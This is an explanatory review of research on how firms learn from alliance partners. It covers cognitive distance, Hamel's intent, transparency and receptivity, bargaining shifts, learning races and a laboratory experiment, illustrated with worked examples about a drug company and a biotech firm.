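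Özman and Llerena, in *Strategic alliances and knowledge flows between firms*, tested for an inverted U between firms' cross-citation before and after an alliance but found none. They studied 128 technology alliances from 1984 to 1987, covering 223 pairs of firms. For each pair, they added the two firms' cross-citation rates in the five years before the alliance and did the same for the five years after it ended. Firms that had cited each other more before the alliance also cited each other more afterwards, with no sign that this relationship weakened among the closest pairs. An extra percentage point in the combined rate before the alliance was associated with about a quarter of a point more after it.

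This is weak evidence against an ideal distance between partners. The researchers used the same citation rate to measure both closeness before the alliance and learning after it, so the link between the two may only show that firms keep citing the patents they already cite. The sample also contained few close pairs. The average combined rate before the alliance was 0.5 per cent and the highest was 9.5 per cent, so there may have been no partners similar enough to have nothing left to learn from each other.

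Özman and Llerena found an inverted U in the length of the alliance, with a peak at roughly two years. Nooteboom and colleagues report that *Empirical tests of optimal cognitive distance* (Wuyts, Colombo and colleagues, 2005) had also confirmed such a pattern. One explanation is that partners become more alike as they work together, so partners who began at a good distance eventually become too similar. Özman and Llerena put more weight on the disadvantage of a long commitment when technology is changing quickly.

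Studies that trace learning through citations also depend on how well citations record it. Corsino, Mariani and Torrisi (2019), in *Firm strategic behavior and the measurement of knowledge flows with patent citations*, compared the citations of 12,619 patented inventions with what the inventors said about their sources. Citations missed some flows of knowledge and recorded others that had not happened. Applicants had supplied only 39 per cent of the citations. But the citations did reflect knowledge from competitors, though not from users, so the method is probably more reliable for alliances between rivals than for alliances with customers.

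### Most partners are further apart than the best distance

More recent evidence points to an inverted U, in which innovation rises and then falls as partners become more similar, but the effects are very small. *Collaboration for the Bioeconomy* (2026), a study of Swedish innovations from 1970 to 2021, measures proximity by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two firms share divided by the number that either has. Two firms with 12 fields each and 4 in common would score 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. Innovation peaked at a proximity of about 0.20, but the average was 0.09 for firms in the bioeconomy (products made from biological resources) and 0.05 for other firms. Few firms were so close to their partners that greater similarity would reduce innovation. Moving from 0.05 to 0.20 would bring an average firm 0.001 more innovations a year, or one every thousand years.

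The three studies that find a peak use different scales, so their best distances cannot be compared. In all three, however, the average firm was further from its partners than the best distance, though only slightly so among the companies that Nooteboom and colleagues studied. Most firms in these samples would therefore have done better with a somewhat more similar partner. This agrees with the straight upward line that Özman and Llerena found and with Lane and Lubatkin's results on similarity. There is much less evidence that partners can be too similar, because so few alliances in the data join firms that are nearly alike.

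### What patent classes leave out

The theory of cognitive distance concerns how people perceive and judge things, and patent classes are a weak proxy for that. Firms that patent in the same classes may disagree about what counts as a convincing experiment, while firms that share no class may understand each other well because the same professor trained their founders. Nooteboom and colleagues concede that they measured only differences in technological knowledge. They suspect that partners do best when they differ in technical knowledge but think alike about trust and the risks of working together. If so, no single distance is best, and researchers who measure only patents may attribute to technology an effect that comes from something else.

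Two studies that don't rely on patent classes also found an inverted U. *Exploiting cognitive distance for enhanced innovative capabilities* found it in a survey of 239 established French companies that worked with startups. Schulze and Brojerdi (2012), in *The Effect of the Distance between Partners' Knowledge Components on Collaborative Innovation*, thought that earlier results conflicted because researchers had ignored differences between types of knowledge. They separated technological from managerial distance in 53 joint development projects and found the inverted U for technological distance. These results make it less likely that the curve is only a quirk of patent data, though the French survey relies on self-reports.

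*When does knowledge acquisition in R&D alliances increase new product development* reports that knowledge from a partner led to more new products when the two firms had similar technologies but distinct product markets. Direct competitors are often similar in both, so comparing only their patents would overstate how useful their knowledge is to each other.

### Partner choice could produce the same curve

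An inverted U between partner distance and learning could arise simply because firms choose their partners. Özman and Llerena cite work by Mowery, Oxley and Silverman which found that alliances are most likely between firms at an intermediate distance. Suppose that distance has no effect on learning, which depends only on the partner's quality, and that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm looking for a partner finds nine willing candidates at an intermediate distance, but only one very close and one very distant. If the firm can recognise quality, the best of the nine will have an average quality of 0.9, while the single candidate at either extreme will average 0.5. Firms with partners at an intermediate distance would therefore learn the most, and a researcher who did not know how they had chosen those partners would attribute the difference to distance.

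The way firms choose partners can also hide a real effect of distance. A firm may accept a very distant partner only when it has a special reason to expect success, such as a scientist who has worked in both fields. The distant alliances in the data would then be better than a typical pairing of distant firms, and the estimated curve would be flatter than the true one.

None of these studies settles which of the two effects is larger. Sampson corrected for how firms choose between a contract and a joint venture, which changed her estimates greatly, but not for how they choose partners. A more convincing test would need alliances in which someone other than the firms chose the partners, such as a government assigning companies to research teams.

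## What makes one partner learn faster than the other?

The distance between two firms is the same for both, so measuring it cannot show which will learn more. In *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, Gary Hamel identifies three determinants of learning that can differ between partners: intent (what a firm wants from the alliance), transparency (what it lets its partner see) and receptivity (what it does with what it sees).

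The study grew out of a worry in the 1980s that new competitors could use joint ventures as a low-cost route to technology and markets. Arthur D. Little's *Collaborating With Potential Competitors* describes Western managers who had become wary of joint ventures for this reason, particularly with Asian partners. Yet few firms could do without alliances altogether.

### Nine alliances

Hamel analysed nine international alliances in detail, mostly between Western and Japanese companies. He interviewed managers and disguised the names of their firms. He wanted to develop a theory rather than test one, and he drew on grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. The researcher sorts what people report into categories, then revises the categories by comparing each new case with the earlier ones. The researcher adds cases that might change the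 theory, even if they are not typical.

Suppose the first interviews suggest that the partner with more engineers on a project learns more. Then the researcher finds an alliance in which the smaller team learned more, and asks what each team's managers had told it to do. If the smaller team's managers had told it to bring the partner's methods back to its own company, while the larger team's had told it only to finish the product, the researcher might replace the category "number of engineers" with "intent".

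This is a good way to discover how unequal learning can arise, but it cannot show how much each cause contributes. The anonymity probably helped executives speak more frankly about partners they still worked with, but it also prevents other researchers from going back to the same companies to check the account or see how those companies fared later.

Hamel concluded that unequal learning changes the partners' relative bargaining power. He also thought that partners may aim to compete with each other as well as collaborate, and that how an alliance runs day to day may affect learning more than its legal structure does.

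### Intent

Hamel defined intent as a firm's "initial propensity to view collaboration as an opportunity to learn" (quoted in *Do firms create value through international strategic alliances?*, 2009). A firm with internalisation intent wants to acquire its partner's skills, while a firm with substitution intent wants to keep relying on the partner for those skills rather than acquire them. Hamel thought that most of the Western firms had substitution intent and that their Japanese partners explicitly meant to learn.

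*Collaborate with Your Competitors—and Win*, a 1989 *Harvard Business Review* article by Hamel, Yves Doz and C. K. Prahalad, contrasts two managers in alliances. One, at a Western company, was comfortable selling what his firm's partner made, and saw no reason to invest in manufacturing as long as the supply was secure. The other, the head of a Japanese company, told his employees that having to collaborate was second best, and that he would feel worse if, after four years, they still could not do what the partner did.

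Hamel traced intent to several features of a firm:

- whether it sees the alliance as a replacement for competing with its partner or as a stage before competing with it;
- how scarce its resources are compared with its ambitions;
- how many of its businesses could use the skill;
- whether it believes that a balance of power between partners can last.

The number of businesses matters because a firm pays to learn a skill only once. Suppose learning antibody design would cost the drug company in the antibody example $30 million, and the skill would be worth $8 million to each programme that used it. With one programme, the company would lose $22 million by learning, so it should leave the work to the biotech firm. With five, it would gain $10 million. Substitution intent is therefore not always complacent, since a firm with a single use for a skill may be right to rely on a partner, much as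 Grant and Baden-Fuller expect.

Hamel argued that a firm learns systematically only if the people who deal with the partner every day share senior managers' intent to learn. If the drug company's board wants to learn antibody design but its visiting chemists believe their job is to deliver one antibody by June, the chemists have little reason to ask how the biotech firm chose it.

It is harder to show that intent causes learning. Hamel largely judged a firm's intent after the outcome had begun to show. By then, managers whose company has learned a lot may remember planning to, and those whose company has learned little may say they never wanted to. Such interview answers would link intent to learning even if intent had no effect.

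The 1989 article has a related problem. According to Mowery and colleagues, it discusses several alliances between American and Japanese firms from which the Japanese firm emerged stronger, and reports that in these "the Japanese company had made a greater effort to learn". This is weak evidence that effort mattered unless we can compare these alliances with ones from which the Japanese firm did not emerge stronger. If the Japanese firm made the greater effort in eight of ten alliances in both groups, effort would not explain the difference in outcomes. Effort would look important if the figure were eight of ten in the first group but only two of ten in the second.

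Mowery and his co-authors cite a survey by Edwin Mansfield (1988), which suggested that Japanese firms were better than American ones at commercialising innovations based on outside technology. They consider this consistent with a stronger wish to learn among Japanese firms, but it is equally consistent with a greater ability to learn. The survey was also not specifically about alliances.

### Transparency

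A partner that wants to learn can do so only if the other firm is open enough to learn from. Hamel calls this openness transparency. It involves more than willingness to share, because a firm can reveal knowledge without deciding to, or be hard to learn from even when it hides nothing.

Part of the difference in learning speed comes from the firm's surroundings, including language. A Japanese engineer who reads English can follow a conversation in an American laboratory, but an American who speaks no Japanese will understand little of what workers in a Japanese factory tell each other. Hamel also pointed to differences in how readily firms accept outsiders. Visitors hear more when the staff invite them to lunch than when they are escorted.

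The kind of skill also matters. Hamel thought a skill is easier to take if it is discrete and people can write it down. The 1989 article uses this to explain part of the imbalance between Western and Asian partners. Western companies often contributed a particular technology, which drawings and manuals can capture, whereas their Asian partners often contributed manufacturing excellence, which is spread across a whole workforce. In such an alliance, the Western firm gives away more even if both sides are equally willing to share.

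A firm that improves its skills quickly is also harder to learn from. Suppose the drug company's chemists need 18 months to master the biotech firm's way of choosing antibodies, but the biotech firm replaces its method every year. By the time the chemists master one version, their partner is already using a newer one. The biotech firm could then risk being fairly open, since most of what it shows will soon be out of date.

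Much of a firm's transparency depends on the employees who deal with its partner. Hamel, Doz and Prahalad observed that Western engineers tended to be proud of their work and enjoyed explaining it. A Japanese manager told them that his company felt no need to show what it knew and was happy to listen, because it usually got what it wanted by being patient. An alliance agreement may list exactly what each side has to disclose, but engineers decide how to answer questions in informal conversation. The design of joint tasks also affects transparency, because employees have far fewer of these conversations when each side works at its own site.

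In Hamel's account, one partner may be more open than the other just because its employees speak a widely known language and its skills are easy to write down, not because it is more generous or careless.

### Receptivity

Receptivity is a firm's capacity to take in the skills it encounters. It overlaps with absorptive capacity, but Hamel put more weight on attitude. A company that has led its industry for decades tends to see itself as the teacher in an alliance and explain away whatever its partner does better, while a latecomer expects to learn. The leader may also have to unlearn habits that a new company never formed. For example, managers at a car maker who have spent their careers keeping large stocks of parts have to stop believing they need those stocks before they can learn to work without them.

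Experience can keep a firm from adopting a partner's methods, even if Cohen and Levinthal are right that prior knowledge helps a firm learn. Knowing the basic science of a field makes those methods easier to understand, but being committed to one way of applying it makes a firm less willing to adopt another. An experienced company may therefore understand a partner's method well and still reject it.

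Too little skill also slows learning. Hamel thought that a firm far behind the leaders in its industry finds it hard to catch up through an alliance. It can't follow what it sees, and it is often in trouble already. Learning takes slack, meaning people and time not needed for today's work, and the firms that most need to learn may have the least of it. If the drug company is about to miss a deadline, it will use its best chemists to meet it rather than send them to watch someone else's experiments.

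What employees learn also has to reach the rest of the firm. Hamel distinguished individual learning from institutional learning, and argued that the second depends on whether a company can collect what its people have learned separately and pass it on. Suppose ten of the drug company's chemists each learn one step of antibody design. The company may be able to design an antibody if they return to one laboratory and work together, but not if they return to ten different departments. Hamel also thought similar facilities at home help, because people can then try out what they saw before they forget it.

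Finally, a firm must be able to keep improving without its partner. Suppose the drug company brings its antibody design up to the biotech firm's level in three years, and the biotech firm keeps improving by 10 per cent a year. If the drug company cannot improve by itself, after another five years it will be at only 1/1.1⁵ ≈ 62 per cent of the biotech firm's level. Hamel thought that a firm's ability to improve alone depends on how deeply it has understood the skill, whether it has enough volume to pay for further investment, and whether it has the discipline to improve continuously.

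Later researchers have used the three determinants in very different settings. For *Determinants of Inter-Partner Learning*, Cleary interviewed key people on both sides of an alliance between a national sports body and a professional franchise. Both organisations had low intent and low receptivity, though the national body was somewhat keener to learn and more open. Cleary concluded that neither was making full use of the alliance. This fits Hamel's theory, since openness is of little use to a partner with little desire or ability to learn. But Cleary organised the interviews around the three determinants, so the study was unlikely to identify a fourth.

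The weakest part of Hamel's account is its extension to whole countries. Mowery and colleagues report that he described British firms as being as arrogant and unreceptive as American ones, and thought French firms came close to the Japanese in their ability to learn from alliances. They point out that this literature never clearly explains how such national traits would arise or persist. The firm-level determinants offer a simpler explanation. Latecomers from any country have more reason to learn and less to unlearn, and many Japanese companies of that period were latecomers to the markets their Western partners led.

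### From unequal learning to a new bargain

A firm's bargaining power in an alliance depends largely on how well it could do without its partner. When a firm learns its partner's skill, it needs the partner less and can ask for better terms or leave.

A standard bargaining model shows how this works. Let V be what firms A and B earn together in a year, and let a and b be what each could earn alone. Suppose that each firm receives what it could earn alone plus half of the extra value that the alliance creates:

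A's share = a + (V − a − b)/2 = (V + a − b)/2

B's share = b + (V − a − b)/2 = (V + b − a)/2

Say the drug company and the biotech firm earn $100 million a year together and could each earn $20 million alone. If they split the gain from working together equally, each gets $50 million. If the drug company then learns enough antibody design to earn $60 million alone, and nothing else changes, it gets $70 million and the biotech firm gets $30 million. The biotech firm is as good at its work as before, but it has lost $20 million a year because its partner needs it less. If the drug company could earn $80 million alone, the two would earn just as much apart and have no reason to continue the alliance.

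In this model, A's faster learning reduces the share of the slower partner, B, only if it raises a by more than it raises V. If the drug company's new skill also lifted the alliance's earnings to $140 million, the biotech firm would still get $50 million, and the drug company would get $90 million. The slower partner is more likely to lose when the faster one can use its new skill alone but the skill adds little to their joint work.

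Equal learning can also end an alliance. If both firms learn enough to earn $40 million alone, they still split the $100 million evenly, but the extra value of working together falls from $60 million to $20 million. That extra value disappears once each firm can earn $50 million alone.

So the length of an alliance is a poor measure of how well it served either partner. An alliance may last because both firms keep contributing something new, because neither has learned anything, or because one has become too dependent to leave. It may end early because both got what they wanted. Hamel concluded that stability and longevity may be the wrong measures of success. The American executive's alliance, for instance, lasted twenty years but created a competitor.

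The legal structure does not necessarily protect the slower partner. A firm may own 51 per cent of a joint venture and appoint its chairman, but it cannot use that control to take back what the other firm's engineers have learned. Doz and Hamel took a similar view in their later book, *Alliance Advantage*. According to IndustryWeek's *New Doz, Hamel Book Explains Alliance-Building Process* (2005), they argue that alliances fail because firms do not manage them over time, rather than because of their initial design.

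*Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (Inkpen and Beamish, 1997) uses the link between learning and bargaining power to explain why so many international joint ventures are unstable. A foreign company often needs a local partner because it does not know the country's customers, officials and labour market. The local partner's bargaining power comes from that knowledge. As the foreign company's managers spend time in the country, they learn much of what the local partner knows, and the original bargain becomes obsolete. In the model above, a rises while b stays the same. The foreign company may then buy out its partner, demand a larger share of the profits or set up on its own.

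Inkpen and Beamish define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one partner did not plan and considers premature. This excludes ventures that end on a date both partners agreed. It includes a venture whose foreign partner always meant to leave after five years but never told the local partner, because the local partner did not plan for the exit. An unstable venture can still be a success for one of its owners.

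The theory applies Hamel's argument to a case where what each side has to learn is fairly clear, but it does not test the argument. Bargaining power can also shift for reasons unrelated to learning. If a government stopped requiring foreign companies to have a local partner, for example, the local firm would lose its bargaining power even if the foreign company had learned nothing. From the rising number of buyouts alone, researchers could not tell whether learning or a rule change had caused the shift.

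Learning intent can cause problems before either partner has learned much. *Do firms create value through international strategic alliances?* notes that distrust and conflict may threaten an alliance if both partners are equally set on internalising each other's skills. A firm with substitution intent is in some ways an easier partner, because it is content to leave the skill with the other firm. Alliances may therefore be calmest when one partner is learning and the other has not considered doing so.

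### Advice for firms that collaborate with rivals

Hamel, Doz and Prahalad did not tell firms to avoid such alliances. *Entry mode dynamics 2* (2009), a textbook chapter on their article, sums up its main advice as learning as much as possible from a partner that is also a rival while giving away as little as possible. The article itself gives four principles:

- collaboration is competition in a different form;
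- harmony is not the most important measure of success;
- cooperation has limits, and a firm must defend itself against losing its advantages;
- learning from the partner is paramount.

The article's example of a good student is the Japanese electronics company NEC, which used a series of alliances to build strong positions in telecommunications, computers and semiconductors while spending a smaller share of its revenue on R&D than some of its main competitors. Its example of a careful teacher is Motorola, which released its microprocessor technology to Toshiba in stages, as Toshiba provided the better access to the Japanese market that it had promised. Motorola could stop if Toshiba broke the agreement, so it did not have to give up its main source of bargaining power at the start.

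Hamel, Doz and Prahalad also advised firms to keep developing their own skills, because otherwise relying on a partner can lead to relying on it more. Suppose a television maker has its partner manufacture one model more cheaply. Its own factory now makes fewer sets, so each costs more, and the firm has a reason to hand over a second model. Its engineers leave for companies that still manufacture, and soon nobody at the firm can judge whether the partner's prices are fair. Each step saves money, but the firm ends up selling another company's products under its own name and loses the absorptive capacity it would need to learn manufacturing again.

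An alliance can also benefit both partners. The article describes a venture to make video recorders in which the French company Thomson wanted to learn manufacturing from JVC, and JVC wanted to learn how to sell in Europe's fragmented markets. Both could gain because each had something the other wanted that would take time to learn.

However, the advice to learn as much and reveal as little as possible is written for one firm, and two partners cannot both succeed at it. If the drug company and the biotech firm each send their best people to watch and tell them to say nothing, neither will learn much, and their work on the antibody may suffer too. Larsson and colleagues later built their theory around this conflict in *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (1998). Whether a firm should follow the advice depends on how much it can gain by using its partner's skills elsewhere, compared with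 what both would gain by making the alliance work.

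## When does an alliance turn into a race?

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, explain learning races by distinguishing two kinds of benefit. A firm earns private benefits alone, by applying what it has learned from the alliance to unrelated operations. The partners earn common benefits by jointly applying what both have learned. In the antibody example, each firm's profit from the new medicine is a common benefit. If the drug company also uses antibody design to develop cancer medicines of its own, its profit from them is a private benefit.

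A firm can collect private benefits as soon as it has learned enough, but neither partner can collect common benefits until both have learned what the joint work requires. If an alliance offered only common benefits, neither partner would gain by finishing first. According to Kapmeier (2003), in *Dynamics of Common Learning in Learning Alliances*, the two would then decide how much to spend as if they were one firm. They would spend at a steady rate until the first milestone and at a higher rate after it, because success would then be more likely.

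If an alliance offered only private benefits, each firm would leave once it had learned what it wanted, even if its partner was still learning. Both firms would therefore hurry, partly to start earning sooner and partly to finish learning before the other left. Most alliances offer both private and common benefits. Khanna and colleagues conclude that competition inside an alliance is most severe when a firm's ratio of private to common benefits is high.

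### Should the first to finish stay?

Suppose the drug company has learned antibody design, while the biotech firm needs two more periods to learn its part of the work. Until then the drug company must keep chemists in the joint laboratory, which costs 3 per period. If it leaves, it saves that money but loses its share of the common benefit. It keeps its private benefits either way, since its chemists already have the skill.

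gain from staying = share of common benefit − cost per period × periods the partner still needs

If its share is 5, staying brings 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, so it leaves. If its share is 10, staying brings 4, so it stays.

The size of the lead also matters. With a share of 5, the drug company would wait for a partner that was one period behind but not for one that was two behind. Two alliances with identical benefits can therefore end differently just because the partners in one learn at more unequal speeds. Instead of leaving, the company can also quietly cut its investment by calling its best chemists home and sending trainees, which costs less than 3 per period and leaves the biotech firm with worse teachers.

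The biotech firm could try to pay the drug company to stay. If the finished medicine is worth 8 to the biotech firm, the firm can offer 2 of that and turn the drug company's loss of 1 into a gain of 1. A contract can keep the drug company's chemists in the laboratory, but getting them to be helpful is harder.

Private benefits do not appear in the formula, but they affect the race indirectly. The prospect of private benefits leads the drug company to put more people on learning, so it finishes with a longer lead. It may also need the same chemists at home to use the skill. If each period of waiting costs it another 3 in delayed private earnings, staying costs 12 in total, and it leaves even when its share is 10.

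The ratio is still only a rough guide. A firm with private benefits of 20 and common benefits of 10 has the same ratio as a firm with 2 and 1, but if staying costs 6, only the first would stay.

### Relative scope

To predict which partner has more to race for, Khanna and colleagues look at what each firm does outside the alliance. Relative scope is the share of a firm's own markets that the alliance covers:

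relative scope = the firm's markets that the alliance covers ÷ all the firm's markets

Suppose the drug company sells medicines for ten diseases, the biotech firm works on two, and the alliance covers those two. The drug company's relative scope is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2, and the biotech firm's is 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0. If antibody skills are worth $4 million for each disease outside the alliance, and each firm earns $6 million for each disease inside it, the drug company has private benefits of 8 × 4 = $32 million and common benefits of 2 × 6 = $12 million, a ratio of about 2.7. The biotech firm has the same common benefits but nowhere else to use what it learns, so its ratio is zero. The biotech firm therefore wants the alliance to last, while the drug company mainly wants to learn quickly. Unlike technological distance, relative scope can differ between two partners, so it can help explain why one of them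 tries harder to learn.

However, relative scope counts markets whether or not the skill is useful in them. If antibodies work against only one of the drug company's eight other diseases, its private benefits are $4 million and its ratio is 0.33. A high relative scope can also mislead, because the biotech firm might use what it learns to enter the market for a third disease.

The definition of private benefits also causes a problem when the partners are rivals. A rival usually fears that its partner will learn the skill and then sell the same product alone, a benefit that is hardly "unrelated" to the alliance. Khanna (1998), in *The Scope of Alliances*, covers this case by defining private benefits more broadly, as those that go to only some of the participants.

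Khanna argues that partners largely choose their mix of private and common benefits when they choose the scope of the alliance. He ranks choosing the scope among the most important tasks for alliance managers and thinks academics have neglected it. Suppose the two firms extend their alliance from two diseases to five, all of which the drug company already treats. On the same figures, the drug company's private benefits fall to $20 million and its common benefits rise to $30 million, so its ratio of private to common benefits drops from 2.7 to 0.67. It now has much more to lose by leaving, and so less reason to race. But a wider alliance also shows each partner more of the other's knowledge, which is why firms often narrow the scope to protect themselves.

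The mix can also change after the partners have signed. Kapmeier points out that a firm lowers its relative scope when it enters new markets outside the alliance. If the biotech firm expands from two diseases to ten, its relative scope falls from 1.0 to 0.2, and it gains a reason to race even though nothing inside the alliance has changed. Khanna therefore warns that researchers who study a single alliance in isolation may miss what drives it.

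### Would a likely loser join the race?

Andrew Inkpen objected in 2000 that Khanna, Gulati and Nohria's framework contained interesting concepts but relied on simple economic models, which left it somewhat detached from how managers run alliances. Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (2000) replied in the same journal with *The economic modeling of strategy process*, arguing that the "clean models" of economics and the "dirty hands" of researchers who study firms up close complement each other.

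That is a fair defence of using models, but the practical difficulty remains. In the example above, the drug company knew whether its share of the common benefit was 5 or 10. Real managers must guess profits that may be years away, and the chemists who decide how much to explain over lunch have probably never seen the guess. The model predicts behaviour well only if the managers and chemists act roughly as the firm's incentives suggest.

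Inkpen later made a more damaging objection, calling the idea of a race "largely unrealistic" because it is unclear why a firm that expects to lose would enter one. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, quote this and offer a model that partly answers it. Two firms decide whether to share knowledge, at a total cost of I, which they split equally. Sharing creates a joint value of V, but it also changes what each could earn alone, to a for the stronger learner and b for the weaker. The firms divide V as in the earlier bargaining model, so the weaker firm shares only if its portion at least covers its half of the cost:

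(V + b − a)/2 ≥ I/2

which is the same as:

V − I ≥ a − b

The net value of sharing must be at least as large as the gap between what the two firms could earn alone.

The stronger firm can influence this gap by choosing how well it prepares to learn. Say V is 100 and b is 10, and the drug company can prepare to learn everything (a = 80) or hold back (a = 50). Preparing costs the same either way.

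| Total cost of sharing (I) | Net value (V − I) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | The drug company learns all it can and gets 75. The biotech firm still gains 5, so it shares. |
| 40 | 60 | The biotech firm would lose 5 if the drug company learned all it could. The drug company holds back and gets 50. |
| 70 | 30 | The biotech firm would lose even if the drug company held back, so neither shares. |

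The first case is the only one in which both firms learn as much as they can, and there the slower partner comes out ahead anyway. In the second, the stronger firm gains by learning less if its partner can see the restraint and the restraint is hard to reverse. Arora and colleagues give the example of Toyota, which separates the consultants who help its suppliers from its purchasing division so that a supplier can accept help without fearing a demand for lower prices.

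A weaker partner can also stay in an alliance while refusing to race. Nypro, a plastics moulder, worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Nypro's senior managers opposed merging the two engineering teams more fully because they feared losing trade secrets and bargaining power. The alliance continued with less sharing.

In the model, the weaker firm foresees how much its partner will learn. A real firm that misjudges this can enter a race it will lose, as the American industrial products company in Hamel's study may have done.

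### Five ways to learn, and a dilemma

Inkpen asks about one firm's choice, but what a firm learns also depends on its partner's choice. Larsson and colleagues combined two of Hamel's determinants, receptivity and transparency, into five learning strategies.

| Strategy | Receptivity | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | High | High |
| Competition | High | None |
| Accommodation | None | High |
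| Avoidance | None | None |
| Compromise | Moderate | Moderate |

Their dilemma is that an open partner invites exploitation, while partners who exploit each other reduce what the alliance can learn as a whole. A small model shows how this happens. Let a firm's learning be its own receptivity times its partner's transparency, with each between 0 and 1. Suppose that what the partner learns costs the firm something, because the partner becomes a stronger rival:

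gain = own learning − c × partner's learning

With c = 0.5, each firm learns 1 and gains 0.5 if both collaborate. If one competes while the other collaborates, the competitor gains 1 and the collaborator loses 0.5. If both compete, neither learns anything and each gains 0. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by 0.5 if it competes, whatever its partner does, but both do worse if both compete than if both collaborate.

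Two firms that compromise, each half receptive and half transparent, learn only 0.25 each, a quarter of what they would learn by collaborating. Two accommodating firms learn nothing, because neither is receptive. The model gives no reason to choose accommodation, but it ignores the cost of learning, which can justify substitution intent.

The firms face a dilemma when c is between 0 and 1, because sharing is good for the pair but each firm would rather receive knowledge without sharing its own. If the benefits of an alliance are mostly common, a partner's learning helps the firm, so c is negative and the firm gains by being open. If c is above 1, both firms are worse off when they share than when they both keep their knowledge secret.

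Repetition can resolve it. Suppose that after each round there is a probability p of another, and that a firm whose partner stops sharing will never share again. Collaboration brings 1 − c in every round, or (1 − c)/(1 − p) on average over the life of the alliance. Cheating brings 1 once and nothing afterwards. Collaboration is at least as good if:

(1 − c)/(1 − p) ≥ 1

which means that p must be at least c. With c at 0.5, an even chance of another round is enough.

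The threat of retaliation deters cheating less well in a learning alliance than in, say, a long series of sales between two firms. A firm that has already learned all it wants loses nothing when its partner stops sharing knowledge, so the threat fails just when the firm is most tempted to cheat. Cheating is also hard to detect, because an engineer who doesn't answer a question may be withholding knowledge or may just be busy.

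Larsson and colleagues expect collective learning to go better where partners have worked together before, trust each other, think long-term and have much to gain from learning. Having much to gain helps only if the gains are common to the partners, since high private stakes make firms race. A comparison of earlier case studies and surveys partly supported the framework but could not test it fully, because many of those studies had ignored either receptivity or transparency.

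### A laboratory test

Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010), in *The Role of Incentives and Communication in Strategic Alliances*, ran a laboratory experiment in which they set the benefits themselves and so did not have to estimate them. They followed Gulati, Khanna and Nohria (1994), who argued that alliances resemble an assurance game more than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a firm does best to cooperate if its partner does. In one of their illustrations, two cooperating firms get 170 each, and a firm that holds back while its partner cooperates gets 120. A firm that cooperates alone gets 100, and if neither cooperates, both get 110. Neither firm gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, so the danger is that a firm will hold back because it fears its partner will.

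The 405 participants were business students, most of them taking an MBA. They played in groups of five, with each student representing a firm in an alliance. The alliance began with a pool of 100 units. In every period, each player received 20 units and decided how many to give to the pool or take from it. Each unit a player held earned $1,000 in experimental money. If the pool reached 150 units, every player also received a bonus, which represented the common benefit. A third of the pool then disappeared, so a successful group started the next period with 100 again. Players knew that there was an 80 per cent chance of another period after each one, and the game lasted 11 periods. The researchers paid them real cash according to their results.

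The groups differed in their bonuses and in whether players could message each other. High bonuses were $35,000 or $40,000, and low ones were $4,000 or $5,000. In mixed groups, three players had high bonuses and two had low ones. The table shows how often the pool reached 150, counting each group once per period.

| Bonuses | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| All low | 0% | Not tested |
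| Mixed | 10% | 22% |
| All high | 27% | 59% |

The zero success rate with low bonuses is unsurprising, because filling the pool cost a group $50,000 in units that players could have kept, and the bonuses added up to only $23,000. The 27 per cent rate with high bonuses shows that good incentives were not enough, because those bonuses added up to $190,000 and every player would have earned more if the group had succeeded. Messages roughly doubled the success rate, and groups that could send them also improved over time. One player who had made a mistake offered to give 15 units in the next period to win back the others' trust.

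Under these payoffs, repetition restrains some players and not others. A player who emptied a pool of 150 units would gain $150,000 at once. If the others then stopped giving, a player with a $35,000 bonus would lose an expected $35,000 ÷ 0.2 = $175,000, so raiding would not pay. A player with a $5,000 bonus would lose only $25,000. In a mixed group, two of the five players therefore had good reason to raid, and the other three had to persuade them not to.

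Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor results of mixed groups to the differences among their members. That may be right, but these groups also had less to gain from success, because their bonuses added up to $120,000 rather than $190,000. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The periods are also not independent, because a group that emptied its pool needed at least two periods of full contributions to reach 150 again. One early raid could therefore produce a string of failures. The simple comparisons count each group's 11 periods as separate observations, which makes the differences between treatments look more certain than they are.

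The game is also closer to sharing a fishery than to learning, because units taken from the pool are gone, whereas a firm still has its method after its partner learns it. No player could become more skilled than another, leave, or choose different partners. The experiment is good evidence that higher common benefits and communication help groups cooperate, but it does not show two firms racing to learn.

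### When the first to finish closes up

Kapmeier (2005), in *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances*, simulated what happens when one partner gets what it wants early. Two firms agree to produce 30 patents together. Without private goals, they reach this target around week 30. If one firm also wants knowledge for 10 patents of its own, its scientists stop sharing once they have it, and the other firm's trust collapses, but by then the alliance has met its target. If the firm wants only 2 private patents, its scientists stop sharing much sooner. Its partner notices and begins withdrawing scientists at about week 17, and the alliance achieves only about 55 per cent of its target.

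Smaller private goals therefore do more damage, which seems to contradict Khanna, Gulati and Nohria. The results differ because, in the simulation, a larger private goal takes longer to satisfy and so keeps the firm cooperative for longer. Kapmeier also assumes that scientists stop sharing as soon as they have met the private goal, however much the firm still stands to gain from the joint work. A firm that weighed the disadvantages of staying against its share of the common benefit might keep sharing. The simulation uses no data from real alliances, but it suggests that a firm should consider how soon its partner will have what it wants, as well as how much that is worth.

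### Creating knowledge together

A firm can race to learn from its partner only if the partner already knows something. *Learning Together and Apart* (2001), by Lubatkin, Florin and Lane, concerns reciprocal learning, in which firms combine their knowledge to create something new. Firms form such alliances partly because breakthroughs increasingly depend on research across disciplines and industries that no single firm can do alone. Kapmeier describes the partners as learning side by side and making discoveries jointly. Kapmeier left relative absorptive capacity out of the 2003 simulation because neither firm is the student or the teacher while both work on the same problem.

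Suppose neither the drug company nor the biotech firm knows how to get an antibody into the brain. The drug company therefore can't learn this from its partner and leave, and leaving early would give up its chance of a joint discovery. But the two firms still have to show each other some of their existing methods to combine them, and either could use the other's methods elsewhere. After the discovery, a firm that treats ten diseases will also have more uses for it than a firm that treats two.

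## Why is know-how hard to take even from an open partner?

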